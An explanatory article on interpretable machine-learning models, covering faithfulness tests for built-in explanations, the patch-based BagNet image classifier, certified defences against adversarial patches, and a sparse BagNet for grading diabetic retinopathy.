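# Hybrid and joint prediction-and-explanation models

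## What it means for a model to predict and explain at once

Hybrid and joint prediction-and-explanation models are machine-learning models that give a reason with each prediction. The more common practice is to train a model for accuracy alone and apply a second method afterwards to explain a particular answer. BagNets, by contrast, classify a picture by adding up evidence from many small patches of it, and Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED) trains a model on examples that include both a correct answer and a reason. A built-in explanation can still describe the model inaccurately, and much of the research is about how to check for this.

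### A small classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as film reviews into positive and negative. It gives each class a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the negative logit is always 0, and the positive logit is the sum of the review's word weights: +2 for "superb", +1.5 for "moving", −1 for "slow", and 0 for any other word. The review "superb acting, moving story, slow start" gets a positive logit of 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, so its probability of being positive is e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^0), or 0.924.

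Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average training loss, a measure of error, over many labelled examples. A common choice of loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If the review is positive and the model gave that class a probability of about 0.92, the loss is 0.08. If the model had given it only 0.10, the loss would be 2.30. This loss does not measure whether a person can follow the result.

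A person can follow this classifier because it is short and each weight belongs to a word. In a deep neural network, the effect of "slow" would depend on the words around it, through millions of weights. Such a network is a black box, a model whose path from input to output is too complex for a person to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to formulas that a company keeps secret, but secrecy is a different problem that changing the architecture would not fix. The type of model alone also doesn't determine whether a person can follow it. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, repeat the researcher Zachary Lipton's point that a linear model with a great many inputs is no easier to read than a compact neural network.

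### Explaining afterwards or from the start

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. LIME, a popular example, removes words from the review in many random combinations, records the finished model's output each time, and fits a small linear model to those outputs. The user reads the small model's weights as the explanation. LIME is attractive because it works on almost any classifier, but the small model only approximates the original.

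Models with built-in explanations come in two broad families. A hybrid model combines a black-box part with a simple, readable part that makes some or all of the predictions, so a reader can at least check the final step of the calculation. Developers train a joint model to output both a prediction and an explanation, but the model need not use the explanation to make the prediction.

Rudin gives the best-known argument for preferring a hybrid or joint model to a post-hoc method. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, the user can't tell whether a given case belongs to the other 10%.

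A substitute model can also match the original's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, and in the data both correlate with race. A substitute that used race could reproduce many of the predictions, and a defendant would then hear that race was the reason even though the original model did not use it. Rudin prefers models whose form is constrained so that people can follow them, and she denies that this must reduce accuracy. Her example is a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs.

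That evidence comes from a table whose columns already mean something, the kind of data Rudin is most confident about. A hybrid model for images first has to get its features from a neural network, and its last step can be readable even if those features are not. For example, anyone can check a weighted sum that includes a feature the developers labelled "beak", but the label may be wrong. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, warn that the values inside such a network may encode spurious correlations or depend on tangled interactions between features, even when the architecture has a separate place for each feature's contribution.

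In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts inside many language networks, which researchers accepted as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on them. Rudin's argument shows that a simplified copy of a black box cannot be right everywhere, but it doesn't show that a network with a readable final layer explains its own predictions accurately.

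### Where the explanation sits

A lot depends on whether the prediction comes out of the explanation, beside it or before it.

In an *explain-then-predict* model, one part produces the explanation and another computes the prediction from it. For text, the explanation is often a rationale, here meaning a few words picked from the input. If the predicting part receives only those words, no other word can directly affect the prediction. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers that give rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) regard such models as faithful by construction, provided that the two parts are independent of each other.

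The guarantee does not cover how the model picked the words. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a doctoral thesis, describes a selector that picks only "amazing" whenever that word occurs in a review, and a predictor that answers "most positive" whenever it receives "amazing". The prediction follows from the selected word, but the rest of the review may have influenced the selector in ways that nobody can tell from that word. The guarantee no longer holds if the predictor also receives the original input. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues tested a design in which one network writes an explanation and a second receives both the question and the explanation. The second network could learn to ignore the explanation.

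A *side-by-side* model computes both outputs from the same input, usually through shared layers. Hase and colleagues trained theirs on a mixed loss,

L = α · L(task) + (1 − α) · L(explanation),

with α = 0.5, so that errors in the label and errors in the wording counted equally. The explanation part of the loss shapes the shared layers during training, and that is the only link. Once training is over, one could cut off the explanation output and every prediction would stay the same. What the developers get is an explanation that resembles the ones in the training data.

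A *predict-then-explain* model first produces an answer, then generates an explanation using that answer as part of its input. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes this as the standard design for models that write explanations for image-and-text tasks, because the explanation generator is easy to add to an existing model. The explanation is likely to fit the answer, even when the answer is wrong, but it cannot have caused the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes requiring that an explanation reflect how the model reaches its prediction, which researchers can test for any design, from requiring that the prediction causally depend on the explanation, which is possible only if the explanation comes first.

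### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what drove the model's prediction, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two, and an explanation can easily have one without the other.

Their example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful comes from a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It will produce what a person would have written, which may have nothing to do with the model's computation. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Rudin mentions a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from one type of machine. An explanation that highlighted this word would be faithful, but no radiologist would accept it as a reason for a diagnosis.

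DeYoung and colleagues used film reviews to measure the gap between how well an explanation matches human judgment and how well it reflects the model. They ranked the words of each review by importance to the same classifier, once by attention weights and once by LIME. The attention ranking agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.417. LIME scored 0.280, barely above the 0.259 of a random ranking. But LIME's top words mattered more to the classifier, since deleting them lowered its confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for the attention ranking's top words.

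Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because someone who already knew what drove the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, although every explanation would be false. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses a separate term, utility, for this kind of practical help. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and would rather measure how faithful it is.

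### Deleting the cited evidence, or keeping only that

Two of the usual tests need nothing more than the model and a way to remove parts of the input. Write x for the input, y for the class that the model predicts, and r for the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = p(y|x) − p(y|x without r)

sufficiency = p(y|x) − p(y|r)

High comprehensiveness means that removing the cited words greatly reduced the model's confidence in its prediction. For sufficiency, a value near zero is good, because it means the cited words alone give the model about the same confidence as the full input. For the toy classifier, with p(positive|x) = 0.924, three candidate rationales score as follows.

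| Cited words | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.622 | 0.302 | 0.881 | 0.043 |
| "slow" | 0.971 | −0.047 | 0.269 | 0.655 |
| "superb", "moving" | 0.269 | 0.655 | 0.971 | −0.047 |

The word "slow" fails both tests as a reason for a positive prediction. Its comprehensiveness is negative because the model grew more confident without it. The longest rationale does best on both tests, partly because of its length. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compare rankings at fixed amounts of text, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

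The two scores can also disagree. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.95 if a review contains "superb" or "moving" or both. In a review with both words, "superb" alone is enough to produce 0.95, so its sufficiency is a perfect 0. But if "superb" is deleted, "moving" keeps the output at 0.95, so the comprehensiveness of "superb" is also 0, as if the word had no influence. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove the stronger result that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders, so the choice of score can affect which explanation is rated better.

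A more basic problem is that an input with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that an image network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a constant colour. A new network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so much of the useful information was still there. Most of the drop came from testing the original network on a kind of image it was not trained on, but a deletion test on that network would have attributed the drop to the missing pixels.

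Their remedy, remove-and-retrain, deletes the supposedly important pixels from both the training and test images and trains a new network each time. This takes a lot of computation, and the new network is not the one whose explanation is being tested. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that blurring the importance maps before the test improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. This is apparently because the test favours deletions in solid blocks.

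Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, instead train the original model partly on texts with most of the words removed. The training data then covers inputs with missing words, and the model under test stays the same. Accuracy dropped by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. This approach suits built-in explanations particularly well because their designers already control the training.

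### Editing the input

It makes little sense to remove some inputs, such as the debt figure on a loan application, but they can be changed. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants a notice of the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices as their main case because the law requires the reasons to be the real ones. If a notice cites high debt, an auditor can lower the debt, leave the rest of the application alone and run the model again. If the score does not change, that is evidence against the notice. The auditor can also change something the notice leaves out, and if that reverses the decision, the notice is missing a reason.

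Edited inputs can look far more natural than inputs with parts removed, though careless edits also produce odd combinations, such as a tiny debt with large monthly repayments. Each edit also tests only one change, at one size.

### Simulatability

Simulatability is how well someone who sees the explanation can predict what the model does on related inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets the test up in two rounds. An observer P receives an input x, the model's answer y and a changed input x′, and guesses the model's answer to x′. Then P guesses again with the explanation e added:

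first guess = P(x, y, x′)

second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

If observers guess right 70% of the time before seeing the explanation and 78% of the time after, the explanation raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points. The first round of guesses is essential, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also stresses, because an observer who knows the subject will often guess right without an explanation.

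In a simpler version, the observer guesses the model's answer to the original input without being told it. An explanation can then succeed just by revealing the answer. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations do this about 97% of the time in one well-known dataset and 85% in another. They therefore split the cases by whether the explanation alone reveals the answer, measure how much the explanations improve the observer's guesses in each group compared with the round without explanations, and average the two gains with equal weight.

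Researchers now often use a language model as the observer because human studies are slow and expensive. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that such observers can score well while barely using the explanations. The researchers balanced the test cases so that always naming the correct class would score 0.5. On several datasets, an observer given only the task description and the class names still scored above 0.7, and explanations added little. When the researchers replaced the class names with neutral labels, the best "explanation" merely named the predicted class. They advise testing on more of the cases that the model gets wrong, where knowing the right answer doesn't help the observer predict the model's answer.

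## How BagNets classify an image from small patches

The toy film-review classifier adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. Before deep learning, the most successful image classifiers worked in nearly the same way. Brendel and Bethge (2019) returned to this approach in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. Their BagNets use a deep neural network to score small patches of an image, then choose the class from a plain average of the scores.

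### Bags of visual words

A bag-of-words model represents a text by how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. Images don't contain a ready-made set of words, so a *bag-of-features* model needs a visual vocabulary. To build one, researchers cut small patches out of many images, describe each patch by a list of numbers, and group similar descriptions into clusters. Each cluster serves as a visual word; one might contain bits of fur and another dark curved edges. To classify a new image, the model counts how often each visual word occurs and passes the counts to a classifier. The counts don't record where in the image each visual word occurred.

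If that classifier is linear, each additional occurrence of a visual word changes a class's logit by a fixed amount, regardless of what else is in the picture. This makes the model easy to interpret but rather crude. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture of only five loose wheels, which would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

The best models of this family reached 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five with the highest logits, while top-1 accuracy counts it only if the correct class has the highest logit. Deep networks then did much better, but they are black boxes that combine information from across the whole image.

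### The network, step by step

BagNets are a modification of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. In a convolutional network, each layer is a grid of units, and each unit computes its values from a small window of the grid below. A first-layer unit with a 3×3 window depends on 3×3 pixels of the image, which are its receptive field. In a second such layer, the receptive field is 5×5 pixels, because each unit covers several overlapping windows. By the last layer of ResNet-50, it is 483×483 pixels according to *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), larger than the 224×224 images the network normally receives.

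Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3×3 windows with 1×1 windows. A unit with a 1×1 window combines only the numbers at a single position, so the receptive field does not grow. BagNet-33 keeps five layers with 3×3 windows, which widen its receptive field from 3 pixels to 5, 9, 17 and then 33. The increases get larger because later layers have coarser grids, whose neighbouring units are further apart in the image. BagNet-17 uses only the first four of these layers, and BagNet-9 only the first three. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the image, and a 9-pixel patch less than 0.2%.

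A prediction takes four steps:

1. The network turns each patch into a description of 2,048 numbers.
2. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, turns the description into one score for each of the 1,000 classes.
3. For each class, the model averages the scores of all the patches. The average is the class's logit.
4. The usual formula turns the logits into probabilities.

The scores for one class, arranged by patch position, form that class's evidence map. In BagNet-33, a new patch starts every 8 pixels, so the patches overlap heavily and the map has 24 × 24 = 576 values. Brendel and Bethge left out the clustering into visual words because they saw no gain in readability from it. The network processes the whole image in one pass, which Brendel explains on the page for the released code, *bag of local features models*, is equivalent to splitting the image into patches because the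 receptive fields are small.

### Why the patch scores add up to the logit

Write f(p) for the description of patch p, N for the number of patches, and w(c) and b(c) for the linear classifier's weights and constant for class c. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages the descriptions first and then classifies the average:

logit(c) = w(c) · [(1/N) Σ f(p)] + b(c)

Taking an average and multiplying by fixed weights are both linear operations, so their order makes no difference:

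logit(c) = (1/N) Σ [w(c) · f(p) + b(c)]

The expression inside the second pair of brackets is the score of patch p for class c. The average of the evidence map is therefore exactly equal to the logit. A nonlinear step after the averaging, such as another hidden layer, would break this equality.

This invented example uses a picture of an angler in a pink shirt holding up a tench, a large freshwater fish. The model has only four patches, two classes and two numbers describing each patch. The weights are (2, −1) for "tench" and (−1, 3) for "flamingo", and the constants are 0.

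| Patch | Description | Tench score | Flamingo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers | (4, 0) | 8 | −4 |
| Side of the fish | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Reeds | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Pink shirt | (1, 2) | 0 | 5 |
| Average | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |

Classifying the average description gives a logit of 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 for tench and −1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 1 for flamingo, the same as averaging each column of scores. Rearranging the four patches would not change either logit. The probability of tench is therefore e^3 / (e^3 + e^1) = 0.881. Each patch contributes a quarter of its score to each logit, so the fingers account for 2 of the 3 points in the tench logit. Without their contribution, the tench logit would be 1 and the flamingo logit 2, and the model would predict flamingo.

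A single class's map can mislead. The reeds raise the tench logit, but they raise the flamingo logit by more, so on balance they count against the tench prediction. To find out why the model preferred one class to another, a reader has to subtract one class's map from the other's.

### Why the patches have to be small

ResNet-50 also ends in an average and a linear classifier, so its logits split up in the same way. Researchers used this to draw maps for ordinary networks before BagNets existed. Brendel and Bethge object that nobody knows how such a map relates to the pixels, because each of its terms can depend on the whole image. A high score at the fish's head might come from the water at the other end of the picture. In a BagNet, a patch's score depends only on the pixels inside that patch.

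Transformers, the other main kind of image network, have the same difficulty. They cut the image into patches, but their attention layers then pass information between all of them. *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) presents a transformer for medical images whose logit is an exact sum over patches, as in a BagNet. By the last layer, though, each patch's description can contain information from anywhere in the image, so the team had to train a second network to estimate which parts of the image each term came from. They call the result approximate.

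Many researchers also read patch scores off transformers whose predictions are not sums over patches. They apply the classifier meant for the model's summary of the whole image to individual patches. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) measured how often this gives patches on the object higher scores than patches on the background. It happened in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, a common transformer, but in only 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, another common one. The DeiT-S/16 map was therefore nearly always inverted, and poor accuracy did not explain the inversion. In a BagNet, the values in the map are the ones the model averages to get the logit, so if the map highlighted the background, the background really would have raised the logit.

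### Training and accuracy

Brendel and Bethge trained their networks with a standard ImageNet script and its default settings. Each training step used 256 images, cropped at random to 224×224 pixels. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, started at 0.01 and fell tenfold every 30 passes through the data. The script needs no patch labels because the loss depends only on the average over the whole image.

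This leaves the meaning of a single patch score somewhat unclear. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches (2022)* notes that it is not clear what label the network assigns to each patch. In the four-patch example, tench scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 would give the same tench logit as 12, 0, 0 and 0, and training would reward them equally.

BagNet-33 reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75% for the older bag-of-features models. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, the network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods (2021)* lists 70.0% for BagNet-9, and its own much shallower patch-based classifier comes close with patches of similar size. Very small patches evidently contain much of the information needed to classify ImageNet images.

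BagNets' readable form also made them slower. They processed about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50 on the same task. BagNet-33 has many more positions to compute because its grid is still 24×24 at the last layer, while ResNet-50's has shrunk to 7×7.

The original BagNet-33 weights have a numerical fault, according to berenslab's *BagNets v2*, an updated version of the code. Some layers have weights close to zero and contribute nothing useful, but they pass on rounding errors. The model's top-1 accuracy is 66.7% at full numerical precision but only 58.0% when some calculations use 16-bit numbers to save time. A retrained version stays at about 65.5% either way.

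### What the maps revealed

For ten randomly chosen test images, Brendel and Bethge drew the evidence map of the predicted class. Most of the evidence lay along the outlines of objects or on predictive details, such as the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin or the eyes and legs of animals, while the forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing.

Searching the whole validation set for the patches that scored highest for a given class revealed more about the features BagNets use. Some of these patches came from images of other classes, where they pushed the model towards a mistake. The highest-scoring patches for "tench", a fish, often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers like to hold the fish up for the camera, so fingers are a good clue to the label even though they are not part of the fish. BagNets recognised book jackets mainly by the lettering, which led to confusion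 with T-shirts and websites. They recognised grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck, although many other people in the dataset also wear suits.

The maps can also help explain strange errors. BagNet-33 classified a picture whose correct label was "cleaver" as "Granny Smith", a green apple. The three patches with the most evidence showed the edges of sliced cucumber, which look like the edge of an apple in a 33-pixel window. The model classified a picture labelled "miniskirt" as "book jacket" because of prominent letters. VGG-16, an older and simpler convolutional network, also misclassified these pictures.

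Brendel and Bethge then tested how much the exact values in the map matter. They replaced every score below a threshold with 0 and every score above it with 1. At certain thresholds, BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original. A rough count of the patches that support each class seems almost enough to classify an image, which makes the model even more like the old method of counting visual words. It also means that people reading a map can mostly ignore fine differences in shade.

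### Do ordinary networks work in the same way?

Brendel and Bethge also argued, from several kinds of evidence, that ordinary deep networks had improved on bag-of-features models mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a fundamentally different way of making decisions. If that were true, we could also learn something about other networks from a BagNet's map.

The logits of BagNets correlate with those of VGG-16, at 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. Brendel and Bethge treat this as only a first hint of similarity, because two models can give similar answers for different reasons. BagNet-33 and ordinary networks also performed poorly on largely the same classes.

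They also used a texture-synthesis program to scramble each photograph, keeping similar local features but removing the overall shape. People found many of the results very hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The test somewhat favours VGG-16, because the program preserves statistics of the hidden layers in this kind of network. The program does not work for ResNets or the similar DenseNets, so the result provides little evidence about them.

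A more general test uses the additivity of BagNets directly. Let ℓ(x) be a class's logit for image x, and let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be changes to separate parts of the image. If the changes lie more than one patch width apart, no patch contains two of them, and for a BagNet

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σ δᵢ) = Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

The equation means that making all the changes at once lowers the logit by the sum of what each change does alone. A network that needed to find both a wheel and a frame before it recognised a bicycle would violate it. Brendel and Bethge divided images into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. The replaced squares covered about a quarter of the image. They then measured how well the two sides of the equation correlated. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart,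 while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

In the last test, Brendel and Bethge used the BagNets' maps to decide which parts of an image to hide from other networks. They divided the image into 784 squares of 8×8 pixels, masked the 100 that ranked highest on a map, and recorded the average probability that remained for the network's leading class. A lower probability means that the masked squares mattered more to the network. They also ranked squares with four post-hoc methods, which had full access to the network under test. DeepLIFT, which traces differences in a network's output back to the input, was the best of the four every time.

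| Network under test | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

On three of the networks, every BagNet's maps did better than DeepLIFT's, although the BagNet maps came from a different model than the one being tested. On VGG-16, DeepLIFT (0.162) beat BagNet-33 (0.193) but not the two smaller BagNets. The networks may rely on the same local features as BagNets, but it is hard to be sure, because deleting the regions highlighted by any map that reliably covers the object would hurt most classifiers, however they work. Like other deletion tests, this one also relies on images unlike the training data.

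Later experiments refined this claim. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut pictures into square tiles and shuffled them. With a 3×3 grid of tiles about 75 pixels wide, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy. With a 6×6 grid of tiles about 37 pixels wide, it kept only 28%, while a ResNet-50 with up-to-date training kept 62% and people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second kept 76%. So the conventionally trained ResNet-50 could largely do without the overall layout, as Brendel and Bethge suggested, but it needed larger intact pieces than a BagNet can use. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend more on local shape than on texture.

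Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, designed a test that a bag-of-features model should fail. They generated pairs of images from the same 16 tiles, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it classifies both correctly, and the chance rate is a little over 1%. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. SigLIP, a transformer trained on images paired with text, scored 77.8%. A transformer trained on ordinary labels scored only 23.6%, despite having about the same ImageNet accuracy as SigLIP. Brendel and Bethge's description therefore fits the networks of their time fairly well but fits some newer ones badly. The comparison also supports another of their conclusions, that a model can do well on ImageNet whether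 or not it is sensitive to how parts fit together.

### How faithful the map is

Removing any patch's contribution from the average changes a BagNet's logit by exactly the amount shown in the map. Few explanations have this property, and there is no separate explainer that could be wrong. Brendel and Bethge therefore suggest using BagNets to check post-hoc methods, whose explanations can be compared with the correct one.

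However, the guarantee applies to patches, not individual pixels. In BagNet-33, a typical pixel lies in about 17 overlapping patches, so a bright spot on the map does not mean that the pixels at its centre were responsible. Painting over part of the image won't reproduce the map's numbers exactly either, because it changes every patch that touches the painted area, and the network gives each of those patches a new score that is not necessarily 0.

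Inside a patch, the model is still a black box. The 3,267 colour values in a 33×33 patch pass through dozens of layers to produce a score. The map can show that a patch with fingers in it added a lot to the tench logit, but people have to look at many such patches to guess whether the skin colour, the gaps between the fingers, or the green behind them was responsible. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this limit and use "interpretability" to mean only how the model combines evidence from patches into a decision.

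Even when the evidence traces the outline of a deer, the model can't have recognised the deer's shape, because no patch contains the whole outline and the average discards the patches' positions. The model found many small pieces of edge that each resembled a piece of deer, and it would have given almost the same answer if they had been scattered around the picture. The map represents this limit correctly, but a reader who doesn't know how the model works could also misread the outline as a sign that the model recognised the shape.

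### Later accuracy and adversarial patches

Better training has made BagNets more accurate, but they still trail ordinary networks. In *PatchCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained BagNet-33 from scratch with a modern recipe and got 73.0% top-1 accuracy, compared with 66.7% for the original weights. Widening the patches to 45 pixels raised accuracy to 74.7%, but ResNet-50 reached 80.1% with the same recipe.

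The same team restricted a transformer so that information passed only within small groups of neighbouring patches. It scored 72.7% with regions of 32×32 pixels and 79.4% with strips 32 pixels wide that ran the full length of the image, against 83.7% for the unrestricted model. The loss seems to come mainly from the small receptive field, and replacing the convolutional network with a newer architecture does not seem to remove it. BagNet-33 processed 192 images a second and ResNet-50 processed 296, a smaller gap than in 2019.

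PatchCURE belongs to a line of security research that found a second use for small receptive fields. An adversarial patch is a pattern, perhaps printed on a sticker, that an attacker designs to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the *PatchGuard* experiments, a patch covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet pictures. One reason is that even a patch this small lies within the receptive field of most positions in the last layer. The other is that the network averages over positions, so the few extremely high scores that the patch produced for the wrong class outweighed the rest.

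Small receptive fields solve the first problem. If the adversarial patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide and a new field starts every s pixels, the attacker can affect at most (p + r − 1)/s positions along each side, rounded up. A 32-pixel adversarial patch covers about 2% of the image. BagNet-17 has 17-pixel fields that start every 8 pixels, so this patch can affect at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 positions along each side. The attacker can therefore change at most 36 of the model's 676 scores for a class.

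To deal with the averaging, PatchGuard sets negative scores to 0 and deletes the 6×6 block with the highest total from each class's evidence map. It then picks the class with the most evidence left. If an attacker puts a lot of false evidence into one block, PatchGuard deletes it, and a small amount has little effect. This makes it possible to calculate whether any adversarial patch of that size could change the answer for a given picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the answer is correct and no such patch can change it.

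*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers (2021)* uses a network similar to a BagNet for the same purpose. PatchCURE keeps the small receptive fields but replaces PatchGuard's deletion step with a procedure that hides different parts of the features in turn and compares the predictions. PatchCleanser, an earlier method, applies the same procedure to the image itself and can use any classifier, but it has to run the whole network many times. The figures below come from the PatchCURE experiments and are for an adversarial patch covering 2% of the image.

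| Defence | Ordinary top-1 accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| PatchCURE with BagNet-17 | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115 |
| PatchCURE with BagNet-33 | 70.8% | 42.2% | 137 |
| PatchCURE with a transformer, 32-pixel regions | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2 |

BagNet-33 has higher ordinary accuracy than BagNet-17 but lower certified accuracy because an attacker can affect more of its scores. The restricted transformer beats both on every measure in the table, so BagNets are no longer the obvious choice when speed matters.

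A defence like PatchGuard also changes what counts as a faithful explanation, because the block of scores it deletes has no effect on the decision, however bright that block looks on the original map. An accurate map of the defended model would have to leave out the negative scores and the deleted block, which can be in a different place for each class.

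## BagNets in eye screening and other medical imaging

A BagNet does not account for how the parts of an image fit together, which lowers its accuracy on everyday photographs. This limitation matters less for a disease whose signs are small and scattered. Diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, starts with tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina (microaneurysms) and small bleeds. A few of these lesions can be enough for a diagnosis, wherever they are in the image.

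In medicine, people want an evidence map to faithfully show what drove the model, mark real signs of disease, and help a clinician decide. Each of these needs its own test, because a map can do the first without the second, or the second without the third.

### Diseases that fit in a patch

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, measured how well a model can diagnose chest X-rays from separate patches. Their model cuts a 512×512 image into 64 squares, scores each square with the same network and averages the logits. They compared it with the same type of network applied to the whole image, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it. Averaged over ten findings, the patch model scored 0.907 and the whole-image model 0.908. The patch model could recognise even an enlarged heart from separate squares, although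 radiologists outline the heart as a whole.

Pneumonia was the exception. Larger patches noticeably improved the result, which suggests its signs are too spread out to fit in a 64-pixel square. A model that averages independent patch scores would miss some signs entirely. For example, it cannot compare the left lung with the right unless a single patch covers both.

The same team uses a thought experiment to show why overlap with disease is a poor measure of faithfulness. Suppose every X-ray with a fracture has the letter R printed on it, every X-ray without one has an L, and the model uses only the letters. A faithful map would highlight the letter and never the fracture. A map that highlighted random bones would sometimes overlap the fracture, so it would score better against radiologists' outlines.

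Something similar happened with a real image, in which the model wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The map traced a chest tube, which doctors use to treat this condition, and marked no disease. A radiologist who saw the map would have had good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

### The sparse BagNet

In *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* (2023), Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues adapted BagNet-33 to retinal photographs. They used 45,923 images from a public competition, each graded 0 (no retinopathy), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (the most advanced stage). Their images were 512×512 pixels, so a 33×33-pixel patch covers about 0.4% of the picture.

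Their first change was to move the classifier ahead of the averaging step. This doesn't affect the logit, but it means every prediction also produces a map for each class. A network that averages the patch descriptions first never computes a map, so drawing one requires running the patches through the network separately.

The second change was a penalty on the map itself. Write A(p, c) for the score of patch p for class c. The training loss becomes

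loss = classification loss + λ · Σ |A(p, c)|

where the sum runs over all patches and classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes a small score towards zero just as hard as a large one. A patch therefore keeps a score only if the score improves the classification by more than it costs. Because this happens during training, the result is a different model, one that bases its decisions on fewer patches. Hiding the weak scores on a finished map would only have changed the picture.

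The team tried a range of penalty strengths (λ) and picked by hand the highest one that did not reduce performance on the validation images too much. They suggest that a manufacturer could instead set a minimum performance and use the strongest penalty that meets it.

The first task was to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4, the cases that a screening programme would refer to a specialist. Accuracy was 94.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 93.6% for the BagNet without the penalty and 92.8% with it. The drop was mostly in sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes that the model detects, which was 81.0%, 77.9% and 75.0% respectively. Lower sensitivity matters in screening because a missed case may go untreated.

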